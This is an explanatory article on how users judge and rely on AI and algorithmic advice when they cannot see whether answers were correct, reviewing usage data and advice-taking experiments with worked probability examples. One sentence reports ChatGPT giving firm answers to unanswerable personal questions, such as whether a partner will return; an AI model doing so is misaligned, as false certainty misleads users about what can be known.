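# How trust in AI changes when users cannot see whether its answers were correct

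## What is missing when a user never learns whether an AI answer was right?

People who ask a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT a question often never find out whether the answer was right. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question people ask outside work, which is whether ice reduces pimples. Suppose ChatGPT replies that it does, because cold brings down swelling. The user holds an ice cube to her chin before bed, and by morning the pimple is smaller. It might have shrunk without the ice, but she has no untreated pimple to compare it with. When she asks her next question, she has to decide how much to rely on ChatGPT without knowing whether its last answer was right.

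The user lacks outcome feedback, which is information that arrives after a decision and shows whether the advice was correct. People get plenty of it elsewhere. A forecast of rain proves right or wrong by the evening, and a driver whose satnav picks a closed road finds out on reaching it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people take advice from one another, and computer scientists have asked the same questions about algorithms and, more recently, chatbots. Some of these researchers have examined what happens to trust when outcome feedback is poor or missing.

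### What people ask chatbots

Requests for information and advice make up a large share of chatbot use. Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. It classified 49% as "Asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% as "Doing" (requesting an output such as an email or code) and 11% as "Expressing" (neither). By late June 2025, Asking had reached 51.6%.

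Newer figures are somewhat lower. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes the global split from Signals, OpenAI's regularly published statistics, as 42.1% Asking, 39.8% Doing and 18.1% Expressing. The drop may be partly an artefact of measurement. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that for mid-2025 the earlier paper put information seeking at 24% of use and Signals puts it at 18.3%, although both rely on the same classifier prompts, and OpenAI has not explained the gap. In the Signals figures for September 2026, practical guidance (such as how-to advice and tutoring) accounts for 28.1% of messages and seeking information for 20.2%, together nearly half. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it probably understates business and technical use. At work people mostly want things done,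 but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is still the largest category outside work.

But Asking made up only 13.9% of the 37,845 Australian conversations that Ma and colleagues analysed themselves. They come from WildChat, a public collection of logs from people who got free chatbot access in return for sharing their transcripts, and there is little reason to think these people resemble ordinary account holders.

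Some of the questions concern serious matters. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health, including requests to check symptoms, according to The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*, which draws on a report from OpenAI. A later paper, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), finds that health and wellness are prominent in personal use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about conflicts with other people. The 15% figure comes from an unpublished OpenAI document that an employee passed to The New York Times. It is much higher than the 1.9% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified as relationships and personal reflection, so the categories must differ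 or use must have changed considerably. The same document describes ChatGPT giving firm answers to questions that nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will come to love the user again.

None of these percentages measures how many answers users cannot confirm. Asking includes "Who was president after Lincoln?", which anyone can look up in seconds, while Doing includes requests for translations into languages the user cannot read and therefore cannot check. The closest thing to outcome data in Chatterji and colleagues' paper is a classifier that detects satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025, it labelled more than four interactions good for every bad one. But this measures whether the user was pleased at the time, so the pimple answer would have scored well whether or not ice works.

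The ratio of good to bad interactions varied by topic. It was more than 7 to 1 for self-expression, but only 2.7 to 1 for technical help and 1.7 to 1 for multimedia. In the two low-scoring topics, users can often see a failure because the code does not run or the picture shows the wrong thing. ChatGPT may have been worse at these topics, but the same pattern would also be expected if people complained mainly about errors they can see.

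### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on AI advice has to distinguish trust from reliance, although the word "trust" covers both in ordinary speech. Trust here means a user's belief or attitude about how far she can depend on an AI system's answers. Researchers usually measure it with ratings, such as how competent the system seems on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, and researchers measure it by how often, or how far, she adopts it.

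Trust in an AI and reliance on it can easily differ. For example, two colleagues might use a chatbot to translate customers' emails from Polish. Ana reads no Polish and rates the chatbot 3 out of 7 for trustworthiness, but she acts on every translation because the inbox is full and she has no other way to read the emails. Ben studied Polish at university and rates it 6 out of 7, but he rewrites one translation in three because he can see a better wording. Someone who saw only the ratings would guess that Ben relies on it more. Reliance depends on the alternatives, the time available and the stakes as well as on trust, so researchers who collect only ratings can miss what users will do. If they record only behaviour, they can mistake necessity for confidence.

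Calibration of trust is how closely a user's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's accuracy. If the Polish translations are correct 95% of the time, Ana's behaviour is about right but her rating is too low. Over-reliance means adopting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and the same user can do both within a few hours.

### How researchers measure reliance

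The standard laboratory tool is the judge-advisor experiment. The participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. By comparing the participant's two answers, the researcher can see any movement towards the advice.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) gave participants 22 pieces of information about a speed dater and his or her date, and asked them to predict whether the speed dater would want to meet the date again. Participants then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and whether it agreed with theirs, and submitted a final prediction. They did this 30 times. The dates had really taken place, so Lu and Yin could check the predictions against what had happened, but in the first of their three experiments they told participants nothing about how well the model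 was doing.

A newer variant adds a conversation between the first and second answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. In most of the experiments the advisor was a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Participants also rated the advisor at the end, so the study measured trust as well as reliance.

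For numerical estimates the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a user guesses that a drive will take 300 minutes, a chatbot estimates 400, and she settles on 350. Her weight on advice is 0.5, because she moved 50 of the 100 minutes between her guess and the chatbot's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it outright. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is zero. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way, or from three who adopted the advice outright and seven who ignored it.

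How much weight a user should give a chatbot's estimate depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose neither one's estimates run systematically high or low, and their errors are unrelated. If the user's errors have standard deviation s and the chatbot's have standard deviation t, the combined estimate has the smallest expected squared error when the chatbot's estimate gets a weight of s² ÷ (s² + t²). If they are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5. If s is 20 minutes and t is 10, it is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. A user who has never seen how the chatbot's estimates turn out does not know t, and very likely does not know s either.

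For choices between fixed options, researchers can use the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the advisor's answer. It excludes cases where the two agreed from the start, because researchers learn nothing from a match if the participant had already chosen that answer.

A reasonable-looking switch fraction can hide poor judgement. If the advisor is right in six of ten disagreements on two-option questions, a participant who switches six times appears to have matched the advisor's accuracy. But if three of those switches were to wrong answers, she also turned down three right ones and ends with four correct answers out of ten, the same as if she had ignored the advisor. Switching every time would have given her six.

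### What outcomes would teach

In the simplest model of learning about an advisor, each answer has the same unknown probability of being right, and the user's belief about that probability is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). She adds one to a each time she sees that an answer was right and one to b each time she sees that it was wrong, so a and b work like running counts. Her best estimate of the advisor's accuracy is the mean, a ÷ (a + b).

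The starting values represent what a user believed beforehand. A user who starts at Beta(8, 2) expects the chatbot to be right 80% of the time. If she then sees five right answers and five wrong ones, she moves to Beta(13, 7), which has a mean of 65%. A user who starts at Beta(80, 20) also expects 80%, but as firmly as if he had already seen a hundred outcomes, so the same ten answers lower his estimate only to 77%.

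When users learn whether enough answers were right, their starting estimates stop mattering much. Suppose an optimist starts at Beta(8, 2), expecting 80% of a chatbot's answers to be right, and a sceptic starts at Beta(2, 8), expecting 20%. If both learn that 90 out of 100 answers were right, the optimist's estimate becomes 98 ÷ 110, or 89%, and the sceptic's becomes 92 ÷ 110, or 84%. If the outcomes are hidden and no other evidence comes in, neither has anything to add to their counts, so their estimates stay at 80% and 20% however much they use the chatbot.

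This is a crude benchmark for an ideal learner. Real chatbots are better at some subjects than others, so a careful user would keep a separate pair of counts for each subject.

### How feedback falls short

In the simplest case, the user gets no feedback at all. Suppose a walker describes a bird call she heard yesterday and asks a chatbot which bird made it. The bird is gone, so she can't check the answer, and her counts of the chatbot's right and wrong answers stay the same.

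Sometimes users can find out whether an answer was right, but only much later. Lu and Yin mention long-term investment as an area where years may pass before anyone can judge a model. A thirty-year-old who asks a chatbot how to divide her pension savings between shares and bonds faces that delay. By the time she sees the result, the model that advised her will probably no longer be in use. Chatterji and colleagues list six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, that had powered ChatGPT in less than three years.

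A student who hands in twenty exercises done with a chatbot and gets back only a mark of 14 out of 20 learns how many answers were right, but not which ones. If every answer was the chatbot's, the total is enough for the simple model, because she can add 14 to the count of right answers and 6 to the count of wrong ones. But she can't tell from the mark whether, for example, the chatbot handled the algebra and failed at the geometry. If some of the answers were her own, she also can't tell which mistakes were hers and which were the chatbot's.

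Feedback is selective when it depends on what the user chose to do. For example, a user asks a chatbot whether an advertised second-hand car is worth the trip. The chatbot advises against it, so she stays at home and never learns that the car was fine.

The ice on the pimple is a case of confounding, where the user sees a result that other causes could have produced. Suppose she thought the answer was 80% likely to be right, and that pimples shrink overnight in 95% of cases if ice works and in 90% if it does nothing. Seeing the pimple shrink should then raise her 80% to about 81%. If she instead counts it as a full success, and does the same with nine other remedies for things that get better by themselves, her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy rises from 80%, or Beta(8, 2), to 90%, or Beta(18, 2), on almost no evidence.

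### What can move trust without outcomes

A user's trust in an AI can change without her learning whether its answers were right. The cause may be a proxy cue, an observable feature of the answer that she treats as a sign of correctness, such as fluent prose or agreement with what she already thought. She may also assume, for example, that a system that was right about her own field will be as good at tax law. Or she may rely on what other people say, such as a friend's recommendation or a published accuracy figure.

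Any of these cues can be sound evidence, to the extent that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If a chatbot writes equally well in both cases, good writing should not change the user's counts. A user who never learns which answers were right has trouble telling whether a cue is informative. Suppose she starts at Beta(8, 2) and counts every fluent answer as half a success. After a hundred fluent answers she is at Beta(58, 2) and believes the chatbot is right about 97% of the time. She would have reached the same figure if a third of those answers had been wrong.

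## Can people recognise an accurate advisor when outcomes are hidden?

A user who never sees outcomes can still get some evidence about an advisor by comparing its answers with her own. If she is usually right about a subject, an advisor that keeps contradicting her is probably wrong often. The agreement rate, which is how often the advisor's answer matches the one she had already given, can therefore partly replace outcome feedback. How much she can learn from it depends on her own accuracy.

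### What agreement reveals

Suppose a birdwatcher photographs only willow warblers and chiffchaffs, two species that look almost the same. She decides which species each bird is, then shows the picture to two identification apps. Nobody tells her the right answers. She is right 70% of the time, one app 80% and the other 60%.

Write a for the probability that she is right and b for the probability that an app is right. (These are not the counts a and b of the Beta model.) Suppose also that she and the app make independent errors, meaning that their errors fall on the same pictures no more often than chance implies. Then both are right with probability ab, and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Two wrong answers must match when there are only two options, so:

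agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The better app agrees with her on 0.56 + 0.06 = 62% of pictures and the worse one on 0.42 + 0.12 = 54%. Over enough pictures, she could tell which app was better without learning whether any answer was right.

But she would need a lot of pictures to tell the advisors apart. The gap between their agreement rates is the gap in their accuracy multiplied by 2a − 1, so for her a 20-percentage-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in agreement. The last column of the table shows how many questions a user would have to ask each advisor before the expected gap in agreement was twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from luck.

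| User's accuracy | Agreement with an 80% advisor | Agreement with a 60% advisor | Questions needed per advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 60% | 56% | 52% | about 1,240 |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | about 300 |
| 80% | 68% | 56% | about 130 |
| 95% | 77% | 59% | about 50 |

A user who is guessing between two answers learns nothing about an advisor's accuracy from how often they agree, because she agrees with every advisor half the time. Very bad advisors are easier to spot. Jones and colleagues studied chatbots that were always wrong. A birdwatcher who identifies 70% of her pictures correctly would agree with such an advisor on only 30% of them.

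Questions with more possible answers are also easier to learn from, because two people who are both wrong will often give different wrong answers. If there are four options and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the second term of the formula becomes (1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ 3. The birdwatcher would then agree with the two advisors 58% and 46% of the time, a gap of 12 points. Even a user who was right only half the time would agree with them at different rates, 43% and 37%.

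Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) point out in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that a user who treats the agreement rate as an advisor's accuracy will underestimate the advisor unless she is always right herself. Strictly, this applies only to advisors who do better than chance, and she would overestimate one who did worse. Suppose the better app is right on 80 of 100 pictures. The birdwatcher is wrong on 24 of those 80, so she counts the app's answers to them as errors. On another 6 pictures they are both wrong, and she counts the app's answers as correct. She therefore credits it with 80 − 24 + 6 = 62 right answers.

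If she knew her own accuracy, she could undo the error by solving the formula for b:

b = (agreement rate − (1 − a)) ÷ (2a − 1)

With a = 0.7 and 62% agreement, this gives (0.62 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 0.8, which is correct. But an overconfident user who believes she is right 90% of the time would get 0.65 from the same calculation, because she blames the advisor for some of her own mistakes.

### Giving more weight to confident answers

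The birdwatcher will be surer about some pictures than others. Suppose half of her 100 pictures are sharp and she identifies 95% of those correctly, while the other half are so blurred that she is guessing. Over the whole set, her agreement rates with the two apps are 63.5% and 54.5%, and the 9-point gap is only 1.3 times its standard error. If she ignores the blurred pictures, the rates are 77% and 59%. The gap doubles to 18 points and is about twice its standard error, even though she has half as many pictures to go on.

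Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people who cannot see outcomes use an "agreement-in-confidence heuristic", judging an advisor by whether it agrees with them, weighted by their confidence in their own answers. When the advisor agrees, the user treats its advice as correct with a probability equal to her confidence. When it disagrees, she uses one minus her confidence. If she is 95% sure, an agreeing answer adds 0.95 to her count of the advisor's right answers and 0.05 to her count of its wrong ones, and a disagreeing answer does the opposite. If she is 55% sure, the figures are 0.55 and 0.45, so agreement and disagreement have nearly the same effect on her counts.

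This rule helps her rank advisors more than it helps her estimate their accuracy. On questions where she is 95% sure, an advisor with 80% accuracy gets an average credit of only 74%. The rule also leaves out what she already believes about the advisor. Suppose she is 70% sure of an answer and has good reason to think an app is 80% accurate. If the app contradicts her, the rule gives it a 30% chance of being right. But the probability that she is right and the app is wrong is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Given that they disagree, the app therefore has a 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%, chance of being right.

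The heuristic also depends on her confidence tracking her accuracy. If she feels as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones, weighting agreements by her confidence is no more informative than counting them.

### Learning about advisors from dots

To test whether people can learn this way, Pescetelli and Yeung ran a judge-advisor experiment with 46 participants. On each of 500 trials, participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which held more, and rated their confidence. They then received advice from one of four virtual advisors, each with a photograph of a face and a recorded voice, before giving a final answer and a second confidence rating. One box typically held about 210 dots and the other about 190, but the program continually adjusted the difference to keep each participant's accuracy near 71%.

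Two of the advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. All four said "I'm sure" on half their trials and "I think" on the other half. In each pair, one advisor was well calibrated and was always right when it said "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Only half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, but everyone saw their own overall percentage correct after each block of 50 trials. Participants could not use this score to tell which advisor was better, since all four appeared equally often in every block, but it gave them a rough idea of how good they were at the task, which people asking a chatbot about pimples don't get.

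In principle, participants without feedback could detect an advisor's calibration as well as its accuracy. By the agreement formula, a participant who is right 70% of the time should agree with the accurate and calibrated advisor on 70% of trials when the advisor is sure and 54% when it is unsure. With the accurate but uncalibrated advisor, agreement should be 62% in both cases.

After every second block, participants rated each advisor from 1 to 50 for accuracy, confidence, trustworthiness and influence, and Pescetelli and Yeung combined these ratings into one competence score. Across all 46 participants, accurate advisors scored higher than inaccurate ones (p = .003), and calibrated advisors scored higher than uncalibrated ones (p = .001). There was no reliable interaction with feedback, so the experiment did not show that these preferences were weaker among participants who heard no feedback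 tone.

The lack of a significant interaction is weak evidence that people learn equally well in both conditions, because it is also compatible with their learning much less when outcomes are hidden. Within the no-feedback group alone, the effect of accuracy on ratings had p = .07, so a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if accuracy had no effect. In the feedback group, p was .008. Going by the reported statistics, the preference for accurate advisors in the feedback group averaged about 0.6 of its standard deviation across participants. If that is the true size of the preference and hiding outcomes eliminated it completely, an experiment with 23 people in each group would detect the difference between the groups only about half the time. If hiding outcomes halved the preference, the experiment would detect the difference about one time in six.

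The behavioural results are more convincing. Pescetelli and Yeung measured each advisor's influence by how far participants shifted their answer and confidence after the advice. Accurate advisors had more influence than inaccurate ones, and calibrated advisors had more influence than less calibrated ones. This was true both for participants who received feedback and for those who were never told whether an answer was right.

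### Choosing an advisor

People often choose which advisor to ask, as well as how much to believe the answer. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine online experiments on this choice and analysed data from 360 participants. In a learning phase, each participant worked with two advisors in turn. They then chose one of the two to consult on each later question. Some participants did the dots task, always without feedback. Others judged whether a twentieth-century event, such as Roger Bannister's four-minute mile, happened before or after a given year, and some participants in this second group saw the correct answer after each question in the learning phase.

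When one advisor was right about 80% of the time and the other about 60%, participants in the dots task picked the more accurate one 57% of the time, a modest but reliable preference (95% confidence interval 52% to 61%). In the dates task, participants without feedback picked the more accurate advisor 45% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. With feedback, they picked that advisor 67% of the time, significantly more than without it, so hiding outcomes did impair learning in this task.

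The agreement formula largely explains why the two tasks differed. Without help, participants got 71% of the dots questions right but only 59% of the dates questions. They also had 60 trials with each advisor in the dots task and 15 in the dates task. By Jaquiery and Yeung's figures, the accurate advisor should have agreed with participants on 62.6% of dots trials and the inaccurate one on 54.2%, a difference of about five agreements in 60 trials. In the dates task, the rates were 55.4% and 51.6%, a difference of little more than half an agreement in 15 trials. Few participants could have noticed this even if they had kept a tally.

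### Advisors who share the user's mistakes

An advisor's agreement with a user is a good guide to its accuracy only if their errors are independent. Suppose a birdwatcher learned to identify warblers from a website with several mislabelled photographs, and the makers of an app trained it on the same website. She and the app will make some of the same mistakes, and when they do, she will take their agreement as a sign that the app is right.

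Someone who knows her own accuracy can use the formula to spot an advisor that agrees with her too often. If their errors are independent and she does better than chance, no advisor can agree with her more often than she is right, because even a perfect advisor disagrees with her whenever she is wrong. A birdwatcher who is right 70% of the time should therefore be suspicious of an app that agrees with her on 80% of pictures.

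In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung built advisors of this kind. They recruited another 46 participants and again gave feedback to half of them. For each advisor, they set one chance of agreeing with the participant when she was right and another when she was wrong. The table shows the design for every ten trials with an advisor. They expected a participant to get seven of the ten right and three wrong.

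| Advisor | Agreements when participant is right (of 7) | Agreements when participant is wrong (of 3) | Accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees more | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees more | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

This time feedback clearly affected the ratings. Participants with feedback rated the accurate advisors as much more competent. Participants without it rated advisors by how much the advisors agreed with them (p < .001), and accuracy had no detectable effect. The advisor who agreed with most of a participant's mistakes got higher ratings than the one who corrected most of them.

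Without feedback, agreement again had a larger effect than accuracy on influence, but accurate advisors also seemed to have somewhat more influence than inaccurate ones with the same agreement rate (p = .05). The agreement-in-confidence heuristic would produce such a difference. People tend to be less sure when they are wrong, and more of the accurate advisors' disagreements came on those trials, so they lost less trust by disagreeing. But this result is right at the conventional threshold for significance, and the ratings did not show the same difference.

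Agreement also raised advisors' ratings and influence among participants who received feedback, although they could have learned from it that agreeing advisors were no more accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people value agreement for its own sake.

The third experiment tested the role of confidence directly. All three advisors had the same accuracy (70%) and the same overall agreement rate (58%), so neither outcomes nor a count of agreements would distinguish them. They differed only on trials where the participant's first answer was right. On those trials, a "bias-sharing" advisor agreed 80% of the time when the participant was very confident and 60% when the participant was unsure. An "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed 70% of the time regardless of confidence.

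The 25 participants with feedback rated the anti-bias advisor highest and the bias-sharing advisor lowest, which makes sense because support is most useful to someone who is unsure. The 23 without feedback rated the bias-sharing advisor highest, as the heuristic predicts. However, the heuristic also predicts that the biggest gap will be between the bias-sharing and anti-bias advisors, and that gap was not significant even on a one-tailed test (p = .07). The bias-sharing advisor was rated significantly higher than the unbiased one, who came last, an unpredicted result. I think the experiment is good evidence that confidence affects what people learn about advisors, but weaker evidence for the exact heuristic.

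Jaquiery and Yeung found that agreement also affects whom people choose to consult. Without feedback, participants preferred the advisor who agreed with them more often, choosing that advisor 61% of the time in the dots task and 63% in the dates task. The two advisors were equally accurate in the dots task, but in the dates task the one who agreed less often was slightly more accurate and improved participants' answers more. In the dates experiment with feedback, participants chose the advisor who agreed more often 52% of the time, close to chance, although the difference between the two dates experiments was not statistically significant.

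Participants also had to choose between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one. Without feedback, they picked the agreeable advisor 46% of the time in the dots task and 51% in the dates task, and neither figure differs reliably from half. If they had judged accuracy by agreement, they should have favoured him. With feedback, they picked him only 17% of the time. Choices varied widely within the no-feedback groups, where some participants always chose the accurate advisor and others always chose the agreeable one.

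Jaquiery and Yeung offer several explanations. Some people may prefer accuracy and others agreement, so the two preferences cancel out. Some participants may have found it suspicious that the agreeable advisor in the dots task agreed with them on 80% of trials, whether or not they had any idea of the answer. Or people may have settled on a favourite for arbitrary reasons. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) also found large individual differences in how people use advice once they have it. Their participants tended either to ignore advice or to accept it outright, in proportions that varied from person to person, whereas a Bayesian would have adjusted by degrees.

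### What happens in a network

Pescetelli and Yeung ran computer simulations of groups in which every member judged the others by confidence-weighted agreement. The agents repeatedly decided whether something belonged to category A or B, consulted one another and updated their trust.

When the agents had no shared biases, they trusted accurate advisors more, even without feedback. Agents who were bad at the task were worse at telling good advisors from bad ones, as expected from the factor 2a − 1. Giving less weight to advice from agents they distrusted also protected good performers from the bad performers' advice.

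Pescetelli and Yeung created two equally accurate groups of agents, one inclined to expect A and the other to expect B. When feedback was scarce, agents came to trust members of their own group more than outsiders, but more feedback reduced this effect. The effect was strongest when the evidence was weak, because agents then relied more on their prior expectations.

In another simulation, agents could revise their biases after 500 rounds. When they consulted partners at random, both groups soon lost their biases, even without feedback. When they consulted the agents they trusted most and feedback was scarce, the biases persisted because each agent mostly heard from others who made the same mistakes. These results follow from the rules that Pescetelli and Yeung gave the agents, so they don't show how often real groups behave this way.

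### Numerical advice

A user can learn more about an advisor from estimates on a scale than from choices between two options, because she can see how far apart their answers are. The typical (root mean square) distance between their estimates is √(s² + t²), where s and t are again the standard deviations of her errors and the advisor's, under the same assumptions as the formula for the best weight on advice. If her estimates of driving times have s = 20 minutes, she will typically be 22 minutes away from an advisor with t = 10 and 36 minutes away from one with t = 30, a difference that is easy to notice. If she is a poor judge with s = 60, the distances are 61 and 67 minutes, so the two advisors look much the same.

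A user who has no estimate of her own can still reject answers that conflict with what she knows. She may have no idea how long the drive takes, but she can rule out four minutes. If she knows only that Bannister ran his mile after the Second World War, she can rule out 1938. When an advisor gives a range, such as 1950 to 1957, its width shows how precise the advisor claims to be, but a user who cannot see outcomes can catch a bad range only when it conflicts with something she knows.

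In Jaquiery and Yeung's last dates experiments, participants answered by placing a marker on a timeline. The accurate advisor's marker was on average about 16 years from the participant's own, and the agreeable advisor's was about 4 years away. Participants without feedback still picked the accurate advisor about half the time, even though the agreeable one should have looked far better judged by distance alone. Partial knowledge might help to explain this. Perhaps some participants recognised the right year, or at least the right decade, when they saw it, but the experiments did not test this.

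*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reported four studies of advice on numerical judgements. Three measured how much weight people gave to advice, and the fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed views of advisors quickly and revised them asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Jaquiery and Yeung cite this work as evidence that people can tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. But the asymmetry could work against good advisors if people treat disagreement as a sign of error, because even an advisor with 80% accuracy will contradict a user with 70% accuracy on 38% of two-option questions.

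### The conditions for learning without outcomes

People can learn which advisors are accurate without seeing outcomes, but the evidence for this comes from favourable conditions. In the dots task, the participants who learned this did much better than chance on their own, had dozens of trials or more with each advisor, and had advisors whose errors were independent of theirs. In the dates task without feedback, participants knew less and had only 15 questions per advisor, and the preference for accurate advisors disappeared. When advisors shared the participants' errors, agreement became a misleading sign of accuracy.

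The experiments also required every participant to answer before seeing the advice. A user who asks a chatbot which of two medicines is safer with alcohol often has no opinion of her own to compare with the reply. She could write down a guess first, but if she has no knowledge to base it on, she can't judge the chatbot's accuracy by whether it agrees with her.

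## What do outcomes teach users of an algorithm, and what if they come late, rarely or in summary?

A user with no opinion of her own could still learn how accurate a chatbot was if someone told her afterwards which of its answers were right. Several experiments have given people this information about algorithms, usually within seconds of each decision. Chatbot users rarely get feedback like this, but the results show how much people learn when feedback is good.

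### Outcomes after every forecast

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 800 and 711 participants. Participants estimated the chance that each of 12 couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's estimates and could revise their own. About half, chosen at random, learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date.

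Feedback increased the weight participants gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 of a standard deviation in both experiments. The AI was more accurate than they were on average, so relying on it more should have improved their estimates. But their accuracy rose by only about 0.16 of a standard deviation in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the effect was not significant.

Some participants also saw charts of the factors behind the AI's estimates, which had no reliable effect on how much they relied on the AI. Among those who saw no charts, 57% of estimates improved after the AI's advice, whether or not participants received feedback. With feedback, the average improvement grew from 31% to 43%, but when the advice made an estimate worse, the average damage also grew, from 62% to 72%. Feedback seems to have taught participants to move their estimates further towards the AI's, but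 not which of the AI's estimates to doubt.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Seeing outcomes can also make people rely less on an algorithm that predicts better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how successful past MBA students had been, as a percentile of their class. One group first saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

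The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, in each of the four studies that compared the two groups. In a later study, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half of theirs. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of the people who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

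The first study suggests that seeing outcomes did not make people worse judges of the model. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often the model's predictions, and their own, fell within five percentiles of the truth. Each prediction that close earned a dollar, so the actual rates can be calculated from the bonuses.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
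|---|---|---|
| Neither perform | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own predictions | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's predictions | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual accuracy | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen only the model perform estimated its performance much more accurately. However, they still overestimated their own by almost 20 percentage points, so they now thought they were better than the model. They made a worse choice even though their trust in the model was better calibrated, because the choice depended on how they compared with the model and they had learned only about the model.

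This can't explain the whole effect. Participants who had seen both the model and a human perform still rated the model slightly above themselves on average, but they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. In three of the four studies, even participants who had seen the model beat them (or, in one study, another participant) were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

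Seeing outcomes increased reliance in Ahn and colleagues' experiments and reduced it in Dietvorst and colleagues'. One possible reason is that people started with different expectations. Someone who expects 47% accuracy and sees about 18% should lose trust. The choice also differed. Ahn and colleagues' participants could move part of the way towards each estimate, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to commit to one forecaster.

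*When Algorithms Err* (2023) provides some support for this second explanation. It reports that an early error reduced reliance on an algorithm substantially and persistently, while a late error had a smaller and temporary effect. An ideal learner would end with the same counts of right and wrong answers whatever their order. When users had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

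### Learning over forty rounds

People who keep seeing outcomes may start to rely on an algorithm that performs better than they do. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 143 German students predicted 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. Each time, they could make their own forecast or leave it to an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. Intuition would be right about half the time, because the price history had no pattern that they could spot. After each round, participants saw what the price had done, how much they had earned, and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

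Participants chose the algorithm in 25% of decisions in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last five. Nearly all of the increase came in the first 20 rounds. After that, they still made about half of the forecasts themselves, although this cost most of them money.

Filiz and colleagues did not include a comparison group that got no feedback, so some of the increase may have had other causes, such as boredom with guessing. If feedback did cause the increase, participants probably learned more about their own accuracy than about the algorithm's, which they already knew.

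People can also keep using an algorithm that performs worse than they do. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022) found that people forecasting stock prices would have done better to ignore a poor algorithm, but gave it some weight even when they could infer that their own forecasts were better.

### Feedback in summary

Feedback often comes as a total, such as a mark of 14 out of 20. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, tested this kind of feedback in three experiments with students in Sydney. They told participants that an algorithm was right 70% of the time. Working alone, participants were right much more often than that on the easier half of the images, but did little better than chance on the harder half. The best strategy was to ignore the algorithm on the easier images and follow it on the harder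 ones.

In the first experiment, 55 participants judged whether mammograms showed cancer and 32 judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They practised on easier images with feedback, then did the main task without feedback. The algorithm's recommendations appeared automatically on some trials. On the harder images, recommendations raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 points for dots. Participants still got only about 60% of these images right, and would have got 70% right by always following the advice. On the easier images they were right about 90% of the time, so they must have overruled most of the bad recommendations. They could do this without feedback because they could see when an image was easy.

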